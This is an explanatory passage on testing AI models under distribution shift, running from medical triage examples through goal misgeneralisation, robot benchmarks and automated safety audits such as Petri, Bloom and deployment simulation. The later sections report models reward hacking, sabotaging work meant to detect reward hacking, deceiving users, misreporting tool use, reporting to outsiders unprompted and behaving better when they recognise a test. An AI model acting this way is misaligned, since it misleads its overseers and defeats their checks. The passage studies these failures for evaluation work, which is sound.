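The total of 72% does not show which patients are affected. Both age groups may have lost 8 points, to 87% and 62%, or the younger group may still be at 95% while the older one has fallen to 56.7%. In the second case, the split between losses within groups and the change in patient mix depends on which hospital's mix is used to weight those losses. Using the first hospital's mix would attribute only 1.3 points to losses within groups and 19.2 to the change in mix, so the developer should state which mix the calculation uses. A change within an age group may also reflect a change in mix that the groups are too coarse to show, for example if the second hospital's older patients are mostly over 85.

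The 80% prediction is a simple case of reweighting, which estimates a score under new conditions by counting some of the original test cases more than others. Each older patient counts six times (0.6 / 0.1) and each younger patient about 0.44 times (0.4 / 0.9). The developer needs only the ages of the second hospital's patients, not their diagnoses. But in a test set of 1,000, the 100 older patients carry 60% of the weight, so the margin of error grows from about 1.6 points to 5.4. Reweighting could not have predicted the other 8 points, because it holds accuracy within each group constant.

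A developer who doesn't know where the model will be used can look for the worst plausible mix of patients. If the share of older patients ranges from 10% to 80% across possible hospitals, the worst case is 80%, with a predicted accuracy of 75%. With many groups, a program can search for the weights that give the lowest score within set limits. The result depends heavily on those limits. Without limits, the program puts all the weight on the worst group. If it can weight individual patients freely, it selects those the model got wrong, and the score is zero. The developer therefore has to define the groups without using the model's errors, and experts have to say which mixes could occur.

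### Calibration

Many models output a probability, and accuracy does not show whether users can rely on it. A model is calibrated if events that it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. In the earlier influenza example, a model that gives every feverish patient a 30% chance of influenza is calibrated in the quiet month, but its estimate is far too low in the epidemic, when 77% of feverish patients have influenza.

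To check calibration, a tester groups cases by predicted probability and compares each prediction with the share of patients who were ill. The tester has to do this for each site and subgroup, since opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose a model gives every patient a 50% chance of being ill, when 30% of younger patients and 70% of older ones are ill. If the two groups are equally large, the model looks perfectly calibrated overall, even though its predictions are off by 20 percentage points in each group.

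A developer can often correct the probabilities with a modest number of labelled local cases. The usual corrections don't change how the model ranks patients, so they can't fix a model that ranks healthy patients above ill ones.

### Whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy elsewhere

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that the models that score best on familiar data often score best on shifted data too. Where this holds, developers could choose between models using familiar data alone, and would need shifted test sets only to measure how far accuracy drops. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, using a scale that stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line.

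A line fitted to models' accuracy on ordinary and shifted data accounted for nearly all the variation, with an R² of 0.996 for a newly collected version of the ImageNet photographs and 0.984 for the WILDS satellite images. More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line but not away from it. Models could still do much worse on the shifted data, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. *CNS-Bench* reports a similar result for altered images. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their higher accuracy on ordinary images explained the advantage.

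Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The most important for medicine was the tissue dataset, where models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at a new one. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The models that differed only in random seed likewise performed equally well until conditions changed.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the straight line partly reflects the choice of benchmark. Relying on the scanner mark harms a model only where the mark's link with the disease breaks. If the link holds at every hospital in a benchmark, a model that relies on the mark scores well on both familiar and shifted data, and the benchmark can't expose the problem. They derived conditions under which a shift reveals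 such reliance, and showed that the strong positive relation between accuracy on familiar and shifted data should then disappear. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still had it. A developer who sees the relation therefore can't tell from it alone whether the models are robust or the test left the misleading cue in place. To build better tests, they suggest looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break these links.

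An average can also hide a group of cases for which the relation is reversed. Suppose model C scores higher than model D at the familiar hospital, and both then judge 1,000 patients with collapsed lungs at a new one. Of the 700 who already have a chest tube, C gets 679 right and D gets 595. Of the 300 without a tube, C gets 180 right and D gets 225. C is more accurate overall (85.9% to D's 82.0%) but less accurate for the patients who have not been treated.

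In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups without using recorded attributes. They trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the images in the fifth collection, the correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar images and their accuracy on the new ones was 0.86. A program then searched for a large set of the new images with the lowest possible correlation. It found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60, meaning that models with higher accuracy on familiar images tended to do worse on this set. In the other benchmarks, the largest sets with a clearly negative correlation ranged from 6% of the images in a collection of drawings and photographs to about half of the texts in a collection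 of online comments.

Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the reversal also appeared in models that the search had not used, including models with different architectures. Both results are evidence against the reversal being luck, which a search through so many possible subsets might otherwise produce. However, those models were tested on the same images, so the experiment doesn't show that the next 70,000 patients would contain a similar group. The correlation also doesn't measure how much the models differ in accuracy. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. That range matches the sets with a correlation of about −0.3, but a correlation of that size shows only that better models tend to do worse on those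 sets, not that the best model does worst.

It is also hard to say what the images in such a set have in common. In the X-ray set, 68% of patients had a condition in the category "other pleural", compared with 61% overall. For ordinary photographs, the researchers had AI models write descriptions of the sets, but the results were inconsistent. A radiologist looking through the images might do better, although models use some cues that people cannot perceive.

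Developers sometimes try to predict a model's accuracy from its outputs on unlabelled cases, so that they don't have to label new ones. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when a strong misleading correlation differs between subgroups, which is when a developer most needs a warning. A few hundred labelled cases from the place where the model will be used, such as a new hospital, are more dependable.

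### Shifts in what people ask chat models

A chat model's inputs also vary by time, place and user. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They built 192 settings in which the training prompts came from an earlier period, a different user group or a different place than the test prompts. They grouped users by how early they started using the service and how heavily they used it.

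For each setting, they fine-tuned two copies of the same small open model. One learned from the mismatched prompts, and the other from prompts of the same kind as the test. Both then answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer to each. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties:

| What differed | Settings | Comparisons lost by the mismatched model | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
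| Time | 64 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 88% | 1% |

The average loss of 73% in the paper's abstract is the share of comparisons that the mismatched model lost, not a fall in accuracy. A model can lose that often by giving slightly worse answers each time. The average also combines very different results. Ties were common enough in the time settings that two equally good models would each lose about 41% of comparisons, so a loss rate of 44% is only a small disadvantage. The gap did tend to widen as the training prompts became older.

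Some of the striking difference in results for user groups and places may come from how the test was built. On the paper's main measure of similarity, prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods (0.61 against 0.54, where 1 means identical), yet the loss rate was twice as high for user groups. In the time settings, the two models' training data included some of the same months, whereas in the other settings the training sets did not overlap. Heavy users also tended to reuse templates. Seegmiller and Preum removed repeated prompts, but a template with one changed line would remain, so the matched model may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. They also kept only conversations classed as English, but one of their example prompts from Paris is in French.

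The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and learned from at most 10,000 prompts each, so the loss rates don't apply to large commercial chat models, which were trained on far more varied text. The rates are more relevant to a hospital that fine-tunes a small model on its own patients' complaints and then offers it to a hospital in another region.

The matched model is also useful in other tests. When a score falls at a new site, the cases there may be harder, so the developer can compare the original model with one trained on that site's data. The gap between their scores at the site is roughly how much the mismatch lowers the original model's score. If the new model does no better, the developer has little to gain from adapting the original to the site.

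### Testing shifts as they are observed

Except for held-out data, most of these methods require someone to specify the shift in advance. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) observe what has changed in a running system and recreate that change in older data with known answers. They contrast this with earlier studies, in which testers listed every kind of fault and shift while designing the test.

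Their main example is a music service with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls sharply, people may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software may have failed to match listening records to subscribers and entered zeros, in which case the subscribers haven't changed. The model's inputs can look the same in both cases. When listening really fell, reweighting the old data estimated the model's F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) to within 0.01, while assuming no change gave an error of 0.12. When the software failed, the error was 0.16 with reweighting and 0.09 when assuming no change.

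The proposed method therefore handles the two causes separately. Engineers record whether each step in preparing the data succeeded. If half of the matches now fail, they enter zeros for a random half of the old subscribers. They then reweight the old data to reflect changes in the population, using only information that the fault did not affect, such as age or country. They run the model on the resulting data and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

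On 12 public datasets from which the researchers had removed some values, the estimated F1 score was off by an average of 4.8 points when no change was assumed, 4.0 with reweighting alone and 2.6 with both steps. The method can also help choose repairs. In a simulated 12-week run of the subscriber model, one failed match affected many people, but repairing it would have improved the predictions very little. In another week, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled, the method missed a sharp deterioration.

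Leest and colleagues used real data but simulated the faults, and in most of their experiments they assumed that engineers had already identified every fault. Their method is for models already in use, but a hospital could apply it earlier, with unlabelled records from the new site or from a trial in which nobody acts on the output. The developer could compare those records with the original test set, recreate the differences and see which ones matter. This would cover shifts that no expert had listed, provided they appeared in the records. If the hospital is replacing its tablets next month, the records can't yet include faults from the new ones, so the developer still has to ask the staff what might go wrong.

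## Testing agents and chat models in varied simulated settings

Unlike a classifier reading X-rays, an agent affects what it meets next, so a fixed list of inputs can test little beyond its first step. Suppose the hospital turns the triage assistant into an agent that can order a repeat measurement, page a doctor and move patients in the queue. If the developer replays a recorded shift to compare the agent's choices with the nurses', the recording will have no result for a blood pressure reading that the agent orders but the nurses never took. Even an agent that makes the same choice as the nurses 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰). Its other choices may be just as good, but the recording can't show what would have happened next.

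Long conversations have the same problem, because a chat model's first answer affects what the user types next. The developer therefore needs a simulation that responds to what the model does, with patients who get worse while they wait and doctors who don't always answer their pagers.

### What can vary

For the triage agent, the developer could vary at least seven things:

| Factor | Baseline | Changed setting |
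|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Keep the queue safe | Also see every patient within an hour |
| Tools | Pager works | Pager returns an error |
| Permissions | Agent proposes a new order for the queue | Agent can reorder the queue itself |
| Memory | Agent starts each shift afresh | Agent keeps notes from earlier shifts |
| Language | Complaints in English | Complaints that switch between English and Spanish |
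| Length of task | One patient | A twelve-hour shift |
| Others present | A nurse who answers | No nurse at the desk, or a second agent that assigns beds |

A more formal list comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, describe one step of an agent's interaction with its environment. Let s be the state of the world, o what the agent observes, a its action, s′ the next state and r the reward. Then:

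p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o given s) × p(a given s, o) × p(s′ given s, a) × p(r given s, a, s′)

Each of the five factors can change separately. The shift may start with a full waiting room, which changes the initial p(s). A faulty sensor may give a different reading for the same patient, which changes p(o given s). The hospital may run a compressed copy of the model that chooses different actions, which changes p(a given s, o). A doctor may no longer come when paged, which changes p(s′ given s, a). The same outcome may earn a different score, which changes p(r given s, a, s′).

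Comparing the agent's inputs before and after a change can fail to reveal the change. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is mirrored. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so the difference may appear only when the agent moves.

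### Comparing conditions

Wibowo and colleagues propose a five-step procedure. The tester first states when the change happens and whether the agent keeps learning afterwards, and second identifies which of the five factors changes. Third, the tester specifies exactly how the simulation makes the change and includes a no-shift reference, which is the same experiment without the change. Fourth, the tester measures performance. Finally, the tester reports the average and the variation over independent runs, and claims robustness only for the changes tested.

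One of their experiments shows why the reference matters: without it, a harmful change can seem harmless. Agents learned to reach a target on a 30-by-30 grid. After 250 attempts, the researchers changed one factor, and the agents continued to learn for another 150. In one condition, they rounded the numbers the agent used to choose its actions. With a learning method called PPO, the success rate rose from 73% just before the rounding to an average of 81% after it, but agents in the reference runs, which had no rounding, improved more.

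The best method also depended on what changed. When the obstacles began to move, agents trained with DQN succeeded 80% of the time and those trained with PPO 46%. When the researchers shifted the agents' view of the grid by one cell, DQN agents succeeded 44% of the time and PPO agents 76%. These are averages of only five runs on a toy problem, but Wibowo and colleagues found similar reversals in published results for agents that had stopped learning. With a difficult video background, one method of controlling a simulated robot hand succeeded 56% of the time and another 32%. With a very different camera position, the first succeeded 16% of the time and the second 51%.

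For a language-model agent, the tester also has to define the behaviour to count. Suppose the hospital wants to know how often the triage agent marks a patient as seen without a nurse's confirmation. The developer runs the baseline 200 times, changes one factor at a time, and then combines the two factors that seem to matter:

| | Nurse answers | Nurse doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| No waiting-time target | 2 of 200 (1%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
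| One-hour target | 6 of 200 (3%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

The target alone adds 2 percentage points and the silent nurse adds 3, so a developer who added the effects would expect 6% with both. The actual rate is 25%, perhaps because the agent has a reason to clear the queue and nobody to stop it. With more factors, the developer can use the designs that test combinations of conditions in fewer runs, which also cover factors that have no effect alone.

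The difference between 2 and 6 failures could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%, the developer would need about 770 runs of each condition. Studying rare behaviour one factor at a time therefore takes many runs, so it makes sense to use most of them on the conditions that nurses consider most dangerous.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Bengio and colleagues use the example of an agent that ignored a coin once it had moved, the classic case of a failure that appears only when the environment changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained small neural networks on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.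 When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still made its way skilfully to the right-hand end.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent still acts capably in a new environment but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In every training level, the same actions achieved both the intended goal, reaching the coin, and an unintended one, reaching the right-hand end. Testers therefore had to move the coin to find out which goal an agent was pursuing. More tests on levels like those used in training could not have shown this, just as more tests at the first hospital could not have distinguished the two X-ray models that scored 95% there.

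The training levels varied widely because a program generated new ones with different obstacles. This taught the agent to handle unfamiliar levels but not to look for the coin. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect them anywhere. Other tasks needed more variation. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, agents that had always found it in the upper right corner kept heading there even after training in which its position varied slightly. They stopped relying on the corner only when the cheese could appear across a fairly large area.

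Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape. In a third game, agents earned points for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, the agents often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

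Even after seeing such a failure, a tester may not know what the agent has learned. The coin-collecting agent might have learned to head right or to head for the wall, and the researchers needed further experiments to show that heading right better explained its behaviour. They also kept separate counts of runs in which the agent died or got stuck and runs in which it reached the wrong place. The score alone would not have distinguished a clumsy agent from a skilful one with the wrong goal.

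### Robots in changed conditions

Much larger models that control robots can fail in similar ways. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests simulated robot arms on household tasks, such as putting a can of alphabet soup in a basket. It reports that robots kept grasping after the can was gone, moved almost identically when the instruction consisted of meaningless symbols, and reached for the place where the can had usually stood during training.

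They then defined 42 controlled changes, 22 made before the task began and 20 made while the robot was working. The changes affected such things as the positions of objects, the camera, the robot's joints and the wording of the instruction. Applied to 40 tasks, they gave 1,648 valid test cases. The researchers reviewed all of these six times, watching more than 82 hours of recordings to check that each task was still possible. They tested 17 control models on eight of the tasks and used the other 32 for training. The success rates of four of the models show the general pattern:

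| Control model | No change | Change before the task | Change during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

Across all 17, success fell by an average of 32 percentage points when the change came before the task and 26.5 points when it came during the task. FastWAM beat π0.5 in the standard test but lost to it in both changed settings. The timing of a change could matter as much as its kind. LingBot-VA succeeded only 6.3% of the time when the camera changed before the task, but 60.8% when it changed midway. When the change was to where the robot had to put the object, LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time if the change came before the task and 29.2% if it came during the task.

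Some combinations of changes reduced success much more than their separate effects would predict. π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time under one change and 92.5% under another. If the two caused failures independently, it would have succeeded about 65% of the time under both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. Four other models also fell to between 9% and 13%. These scores are suspiciously similar for different models, and the combination may have made most of the tasks impossible. A robot that always completed one of the eight tasks and always failed the other seven would score exactly 12.5%. The review probably did not cover combinations, because its 1,648 cases are nearly all of the 1,680 pairings of one task with one change.

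Training on changed conditions helped with some changes more than others. The researchers gave π0.5 ten demonstrations of each of eight training tasks, covering five kinds of change. On tasks outside this extra training, its success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a changed camera. All of these results come from simulation, so they can't show how a real arm would perform with a worn joint or a slippery can.

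### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour in agentic tasks

A language model can behave well in conversation and badly when it has tools. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues examined what happens when a model learns reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. In programming, for example, a model can make a test program exit before it reports a failure. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about such tricks, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to them.

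The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things it had not been rewarded for, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. After standard safety training, which used prompts like those in ordinary chats, the model appeared aligned in chat-like tests but still showed misaligned behaviour in agentic tasks. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

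The researchers chose tasks because they were open to cheating and told the model about the tricks, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often it does. It is still a strong reason to test agents on agentic tasks. Suppose a developer runs 950 chat tests and 50 agentic tasks, and the model misbehaves in six of the agentic tasks and none of the chats. The overall rate is 0.6%, but the rate in agentic tasks is 12%. The developer should therefore report chat and agentic results separately, just as accuracy should be reported separately for different groups of patients. Developers should likewise vary any feature that the safety training and the tests share, such as language, length or the absence of tools, and report those results separately.

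### Automated auditing with Petri and Bloom

Building a simulated emergency department by hand takes a lot of programming. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool in which language models improvise the simulation instead. The researcher writes a seed instruction, a description of the scenario about a paragraph long. A model called the auditor then writes the tested model's instructions, plays the users and makes up the tool results. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 scales, including one for deceiving the user. To test the triage agent, the developer could ask the auditor to play a nurse who stops replying halfway through a busy shift.

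Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. The models misbehaved in many ways, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic called concerning. Anthropic warns that the scores are usually meaningful only as comparisons, because many of the scenarios don't try to provoke any given behaviour, so a hospital couldn't use them as failure rates.

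Petri can also vary one factor at a time. The researchers noticed in transcripts that an agent sometimes reported its own organisation's wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic considers this generally inappropriate for current systems, because they often misunderstand what they find. The researchers identified four factors that might encourage such reporting and tested each on several models. Models that worked autonomously towards a conflicting goal were much more likely to report wrongdoing to outsiders than models in an assistant's role, which usually told the user instead. Models also reported it less often when the organisation's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. Dramatic hints, such as a note saying that a regulator must not find out, had a measurable effect on only two of the models. Some models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the sea,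 although the documents described this as safe.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, including some in which several agents could collude. It also made the scenarios more realistic, because models that recognise a test may behave differently. After these changes, several models took drastic action on their own initiative less often. Judging from the transcripts, this was probably because opportunities for misbehaviour appeared later and among more ordinary material, so some models missed them. A tester who sees a low rate should therefore check how many runs reached the situation of interest. If the triage agent never notices that the nurse has stopped replying, the run provides no evidence of what the agent would do without her.

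Petri suits exploration, while Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a known behaviour occurs. In Bloom's four stages, models analyse the researcher's description of the behaviour, write scenarios, act them out and score the results from 1 to 10. The main measure is the share of runs that score at least 7. The paper reports results for four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 runs for each behaviour in each model.

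The researchers also tested whether Bloom could detect behaviour they knew was there. They gave ten models secret instructions to behave oddly, for example by flattering users, and compared each with the same model without them. Bloom told the two apart in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, the instructions were to self-promote, but transcripts showed that the ordinary model did so about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom detects strong habits that show up in conversation, but weaker evidence that it detects behaviour that appears only in one rare situation.

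The results also depend on the model that runs the simulation. In tests for a habit of becoming more and more enthusiastic, the altered and ordinary models differed by about one point when GPT-5 ran the simulation and by about six when other models did. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) likewise reports that the behaviour an auditor elicits can depend on the context the auditor receives. A developer comparing two versions of an agent should therefore use the same auditor and instructions for both.

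Bloom's scenarios vary from run to run, so it is a poor choice when a tester needs to change exactly one word. Gupta and colleagues offer fixed single-message tests for this. Bloom also simulates tool results, so it can't show what happens when an agent acts on real files, and its judges may not be able to tell whether a program works. For the triage agent, the developer could use Petri to look for worrying situations and Bloom to estimate how common the behaviour is, then build precise simulations of the few situations that matter most.

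### Checking the automated graders

All of these rates depend on the judges, and the evidence that the judges agree with people is encouraging but limited. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. The correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 1 means that the model and the people ranked the transcripts identically. Opus agreed with people best on very low and very high scores, which is useful because Bloom's main measure counts only high ones. But the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of both Claude models. The 40 transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, which is too few to show much about how well a model judges any one behaviour.

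A more recent check, for *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), used narrower questions. A person reviewed 30 transcripts, ten for each of three judges, without knowing the judges' verdicts. The sample deliberately included borderline cases. One judge agreed with the person on seven of its ten transcripts, and the researchers attributed the disagreement to the person misreading the criteria. They may be right, but seven out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 35% to 93%. The researchers acknowledge that the check can reveal only large errors.

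For Petri's first release, Anthropic compared the judges with one another. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did, and o4-mini tended to give scores of either 1 or 10. *Audit tools of the trade* reports agreement among three judges of 0.75 for sycophancy but 0.63 for compliance with harmful requests, where 1 is perfect agreement. Judges that agree may still share a mistake, so comparing them can't replace checking their scores against people's. For the triage agent, those people should include nurses, since an AI researcher may not know that leaving a patient with a normal pulse in the queue was dangerous.

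By late 2026, developers could use Petri and Bloom together, because version 3 of Petri incorporates Bloom. This version also lets users adjust the auditor and the tested model separately. PyPI's *recent updates for inspect-petri* (2026) dates release 3.0.3 to April. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed it to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. An add-on called Dish runs the tested model inside the software that it will use after release. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) applied Dish to three programming agents, and reports that it can work with any agent's software. A hospital could connect Dish to its real triage software, with the actual instructions and tools, but the auditor would still invent the patients.

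## Replaying real use and keeping tests realistic and contained

A developer whose product already has users can use deployment simulation, which means replaying recorded real conversations or tasks with a new model before its release, instead of inventing users. If the hospital has used one version of the triage assistant for a year, it has thousands of complaints in patients' own words, and it can run the next version on them before any patient uses it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this with ChatGPT.

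### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and software removes identifying information. OpenAI then cuts off each conversation just before one of the old model's replies and has the new model write that reply instead. Automated graders count how many of the new replies show known kinds of bad behaviour, and an automated audit looks for kinds that nobody has listed. OpenAI uses the share of replies that show a behaviour to forecast how common it will be after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI takes the same measurements on real conversations to check the forecast.

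Suppose the hospital replays 10,000 complaints and the new assistant gives unrequested advice about medicines in 20 of them. The hospital would then forecast a rate of 0.2%, which it can check by counting again three months after launch. Most safety tests use prompts chosen for their difficulty, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often things go wrong in ordinary use.

The method replaces only one reply per conversation, so it does not need to simulate a response to what the new model does. OpenAI also tried simulating several turns, but in preliminary experiments this did not noticeably improve the estimates. Replacing one reply could still miss failures that build up slowly. For example, a new model might encourage a user's delusions a little more with each reply, but every replay would start from a conversation in which the old model had not done so.

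### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5 through GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts in advance of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur, such as lying about tool use. For the earlier models, it ran the simulations when the true rates were already available. Those results are weaker evidence, because researchers who can see the true rates may adjust their method until its results match.

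The median error across both kinds of forecast was a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, that means an estimate of 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly tenfold. Because the median combines both kinds of forecast, it is not purely a measure of how well OpenAI predicted the future.

For GPT-5.4 alone, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares the simulation with two simpler ways of estimating a rate. One uses OpenAI's existing sets of challenging prompts, which cover nine of the behaviours, and the other assumes that the new model will behave like the previous one. The table shows how often the simulation came closer to the true rate:

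| Simulation compared with | Behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Behaviours whose rate changed less |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Previous model's rate | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

The simulation was a better predictor than the previous model's rate for only 11 of the 20 behaviours. But relying on the previous rate means assuming that nothing will change, so it cannot reveal the changes a pre-release test is meant to find. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, among behaviours that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. The simulation's weaker results for stable behaviours seem to come partly from a fixed bias, which matters most when there is little real change to detect. These results rest on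 small numbers and come from one release by one company.

The method would also have revealed "calculator hacking" before release. In this behaviour, a model used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. It was most common in GPT-5.1, and it was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. Replaying old conversations can reveal such a failure even if the old model never showed it, because the new model writes the replies. But this is a single case, and OpenAI already knew about the behaviour when it did the analysis.

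OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so rare and severe failures still need targeted tests and red teaming. Some graders also depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and may miss some failures if future models leave out important steps.

### Imperfect simulation and changed users

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people use the new model differently. For example, a web search gives different results in June than it did in March, and people will ask more tax questions once a model becomes good at tax returns.

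After the release, a developer can work out how much of the prediction error came from a change in users' conversations and how much came from the simulation itself. Suppose the simulation predicted 30 bad replies in 100,000 and the true rate is 12, so the prediction was 2.5 times the true rate. The developer replays users' conversations with the new model, using that same model to generate the replies. If the replay gives a rate of 24, the change in conversations accounts for a factor of 30 / 24 = 1.25. The remaining factor of 24 / 12 = 2 comes from the simulation, since the model and the conversations now match those in real use.

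OpenAI made this comparison by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2 and from GPT-5.4. Imperfect simulation caused much of the error, especially in the worst estimates. The company considers this good news because making a simulation more realistic is easier than predicting what users will do. Using the most recent conversations seems to reduce the effect of changes in how people use the model.

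They can't remove it, though. Conversations from the summer contain few complaints about influenza, and a hospital launching its first assistant has no conversations to replay. People who refuse to share their data may also ask about different things from those who agree.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent is harder to replay because its tools read and change files and live systems. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and the files it used may no longer exist when the task is replayed. Letting an untested model repeat those calls on live systems could also damage them.

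OpenAI used 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents based on GPT-5.4 to forecast how agents based on GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. Another language model simulated the tools, with access to a record of the original task, the code as it stood at the time, and a database of earlier tool calls and their results. It could also look up information through read-only connections.

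OpenAI had a program try to tell simulated runs from real ones. The simulated runs passed as real only 11.6% of the time without these extra materials and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected if the program were guessing. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, the rates of misaligned behaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real rates. In the same kind of test, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

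The triage agent could use the same approach. A model simulating the pager system would do better with last month's pager log, which records how long doctors took to answer and what they asked, than with an instruction to imagine a busy hospital.

### A version for outside auditors

Outside auditors usually can't see a company's private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI therefore repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Seegmiller and Preum used to study changes in what people ask. The average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. (Neither figure is comparable with the 1.5 above, which is a median.)

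Estimates from WildChat were often within a factor of three of the true rate, and they ranked the better of two models first more often than chance. An auditor could therefore detect a 20-fold increase in how often a behaviour occurs, but not a doubling. A more recent public collection might give more accurate estimates.

### Test recognition

Test recognition, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can stop a test from measuring what it is supposed to measure. If every simulated patient is called John Smith and arrives exactly ten minutes after the last one, the triage agent might recognise the test and page a doctor promptly in all 200 runs, but be less careful on a real night shift. Bengio and colleagues warn that test recognition could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release.

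Replayed conversations contain fewer clues that they are tests. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it mislabelled. For some standard tests, such as the programming test SWE-Bench, it gave that label almost 100% of the time. OpenAI also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being evaluated and for discussion of oversight, and found similar rates in real and simulated conversations.

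This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 could not easily tell the two apart. However, the standard tests are an easy comparison because they are mostly artificial examples, and a more capable model may notice clues that GPT-5.2 missed.

There is some evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Upstox, an Indian broker that also publishes news, quotes an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. Suspecting that it was under scrutiny had a "moderate effect" on the model's behaviour, generally making it comply more with safety expectations. Tests that the model recognised would therefore make it look safer than it is. Anthropic still thought that it could find the important problems, partly because it also examined the model's internal workings and its behaviour in pilot use.

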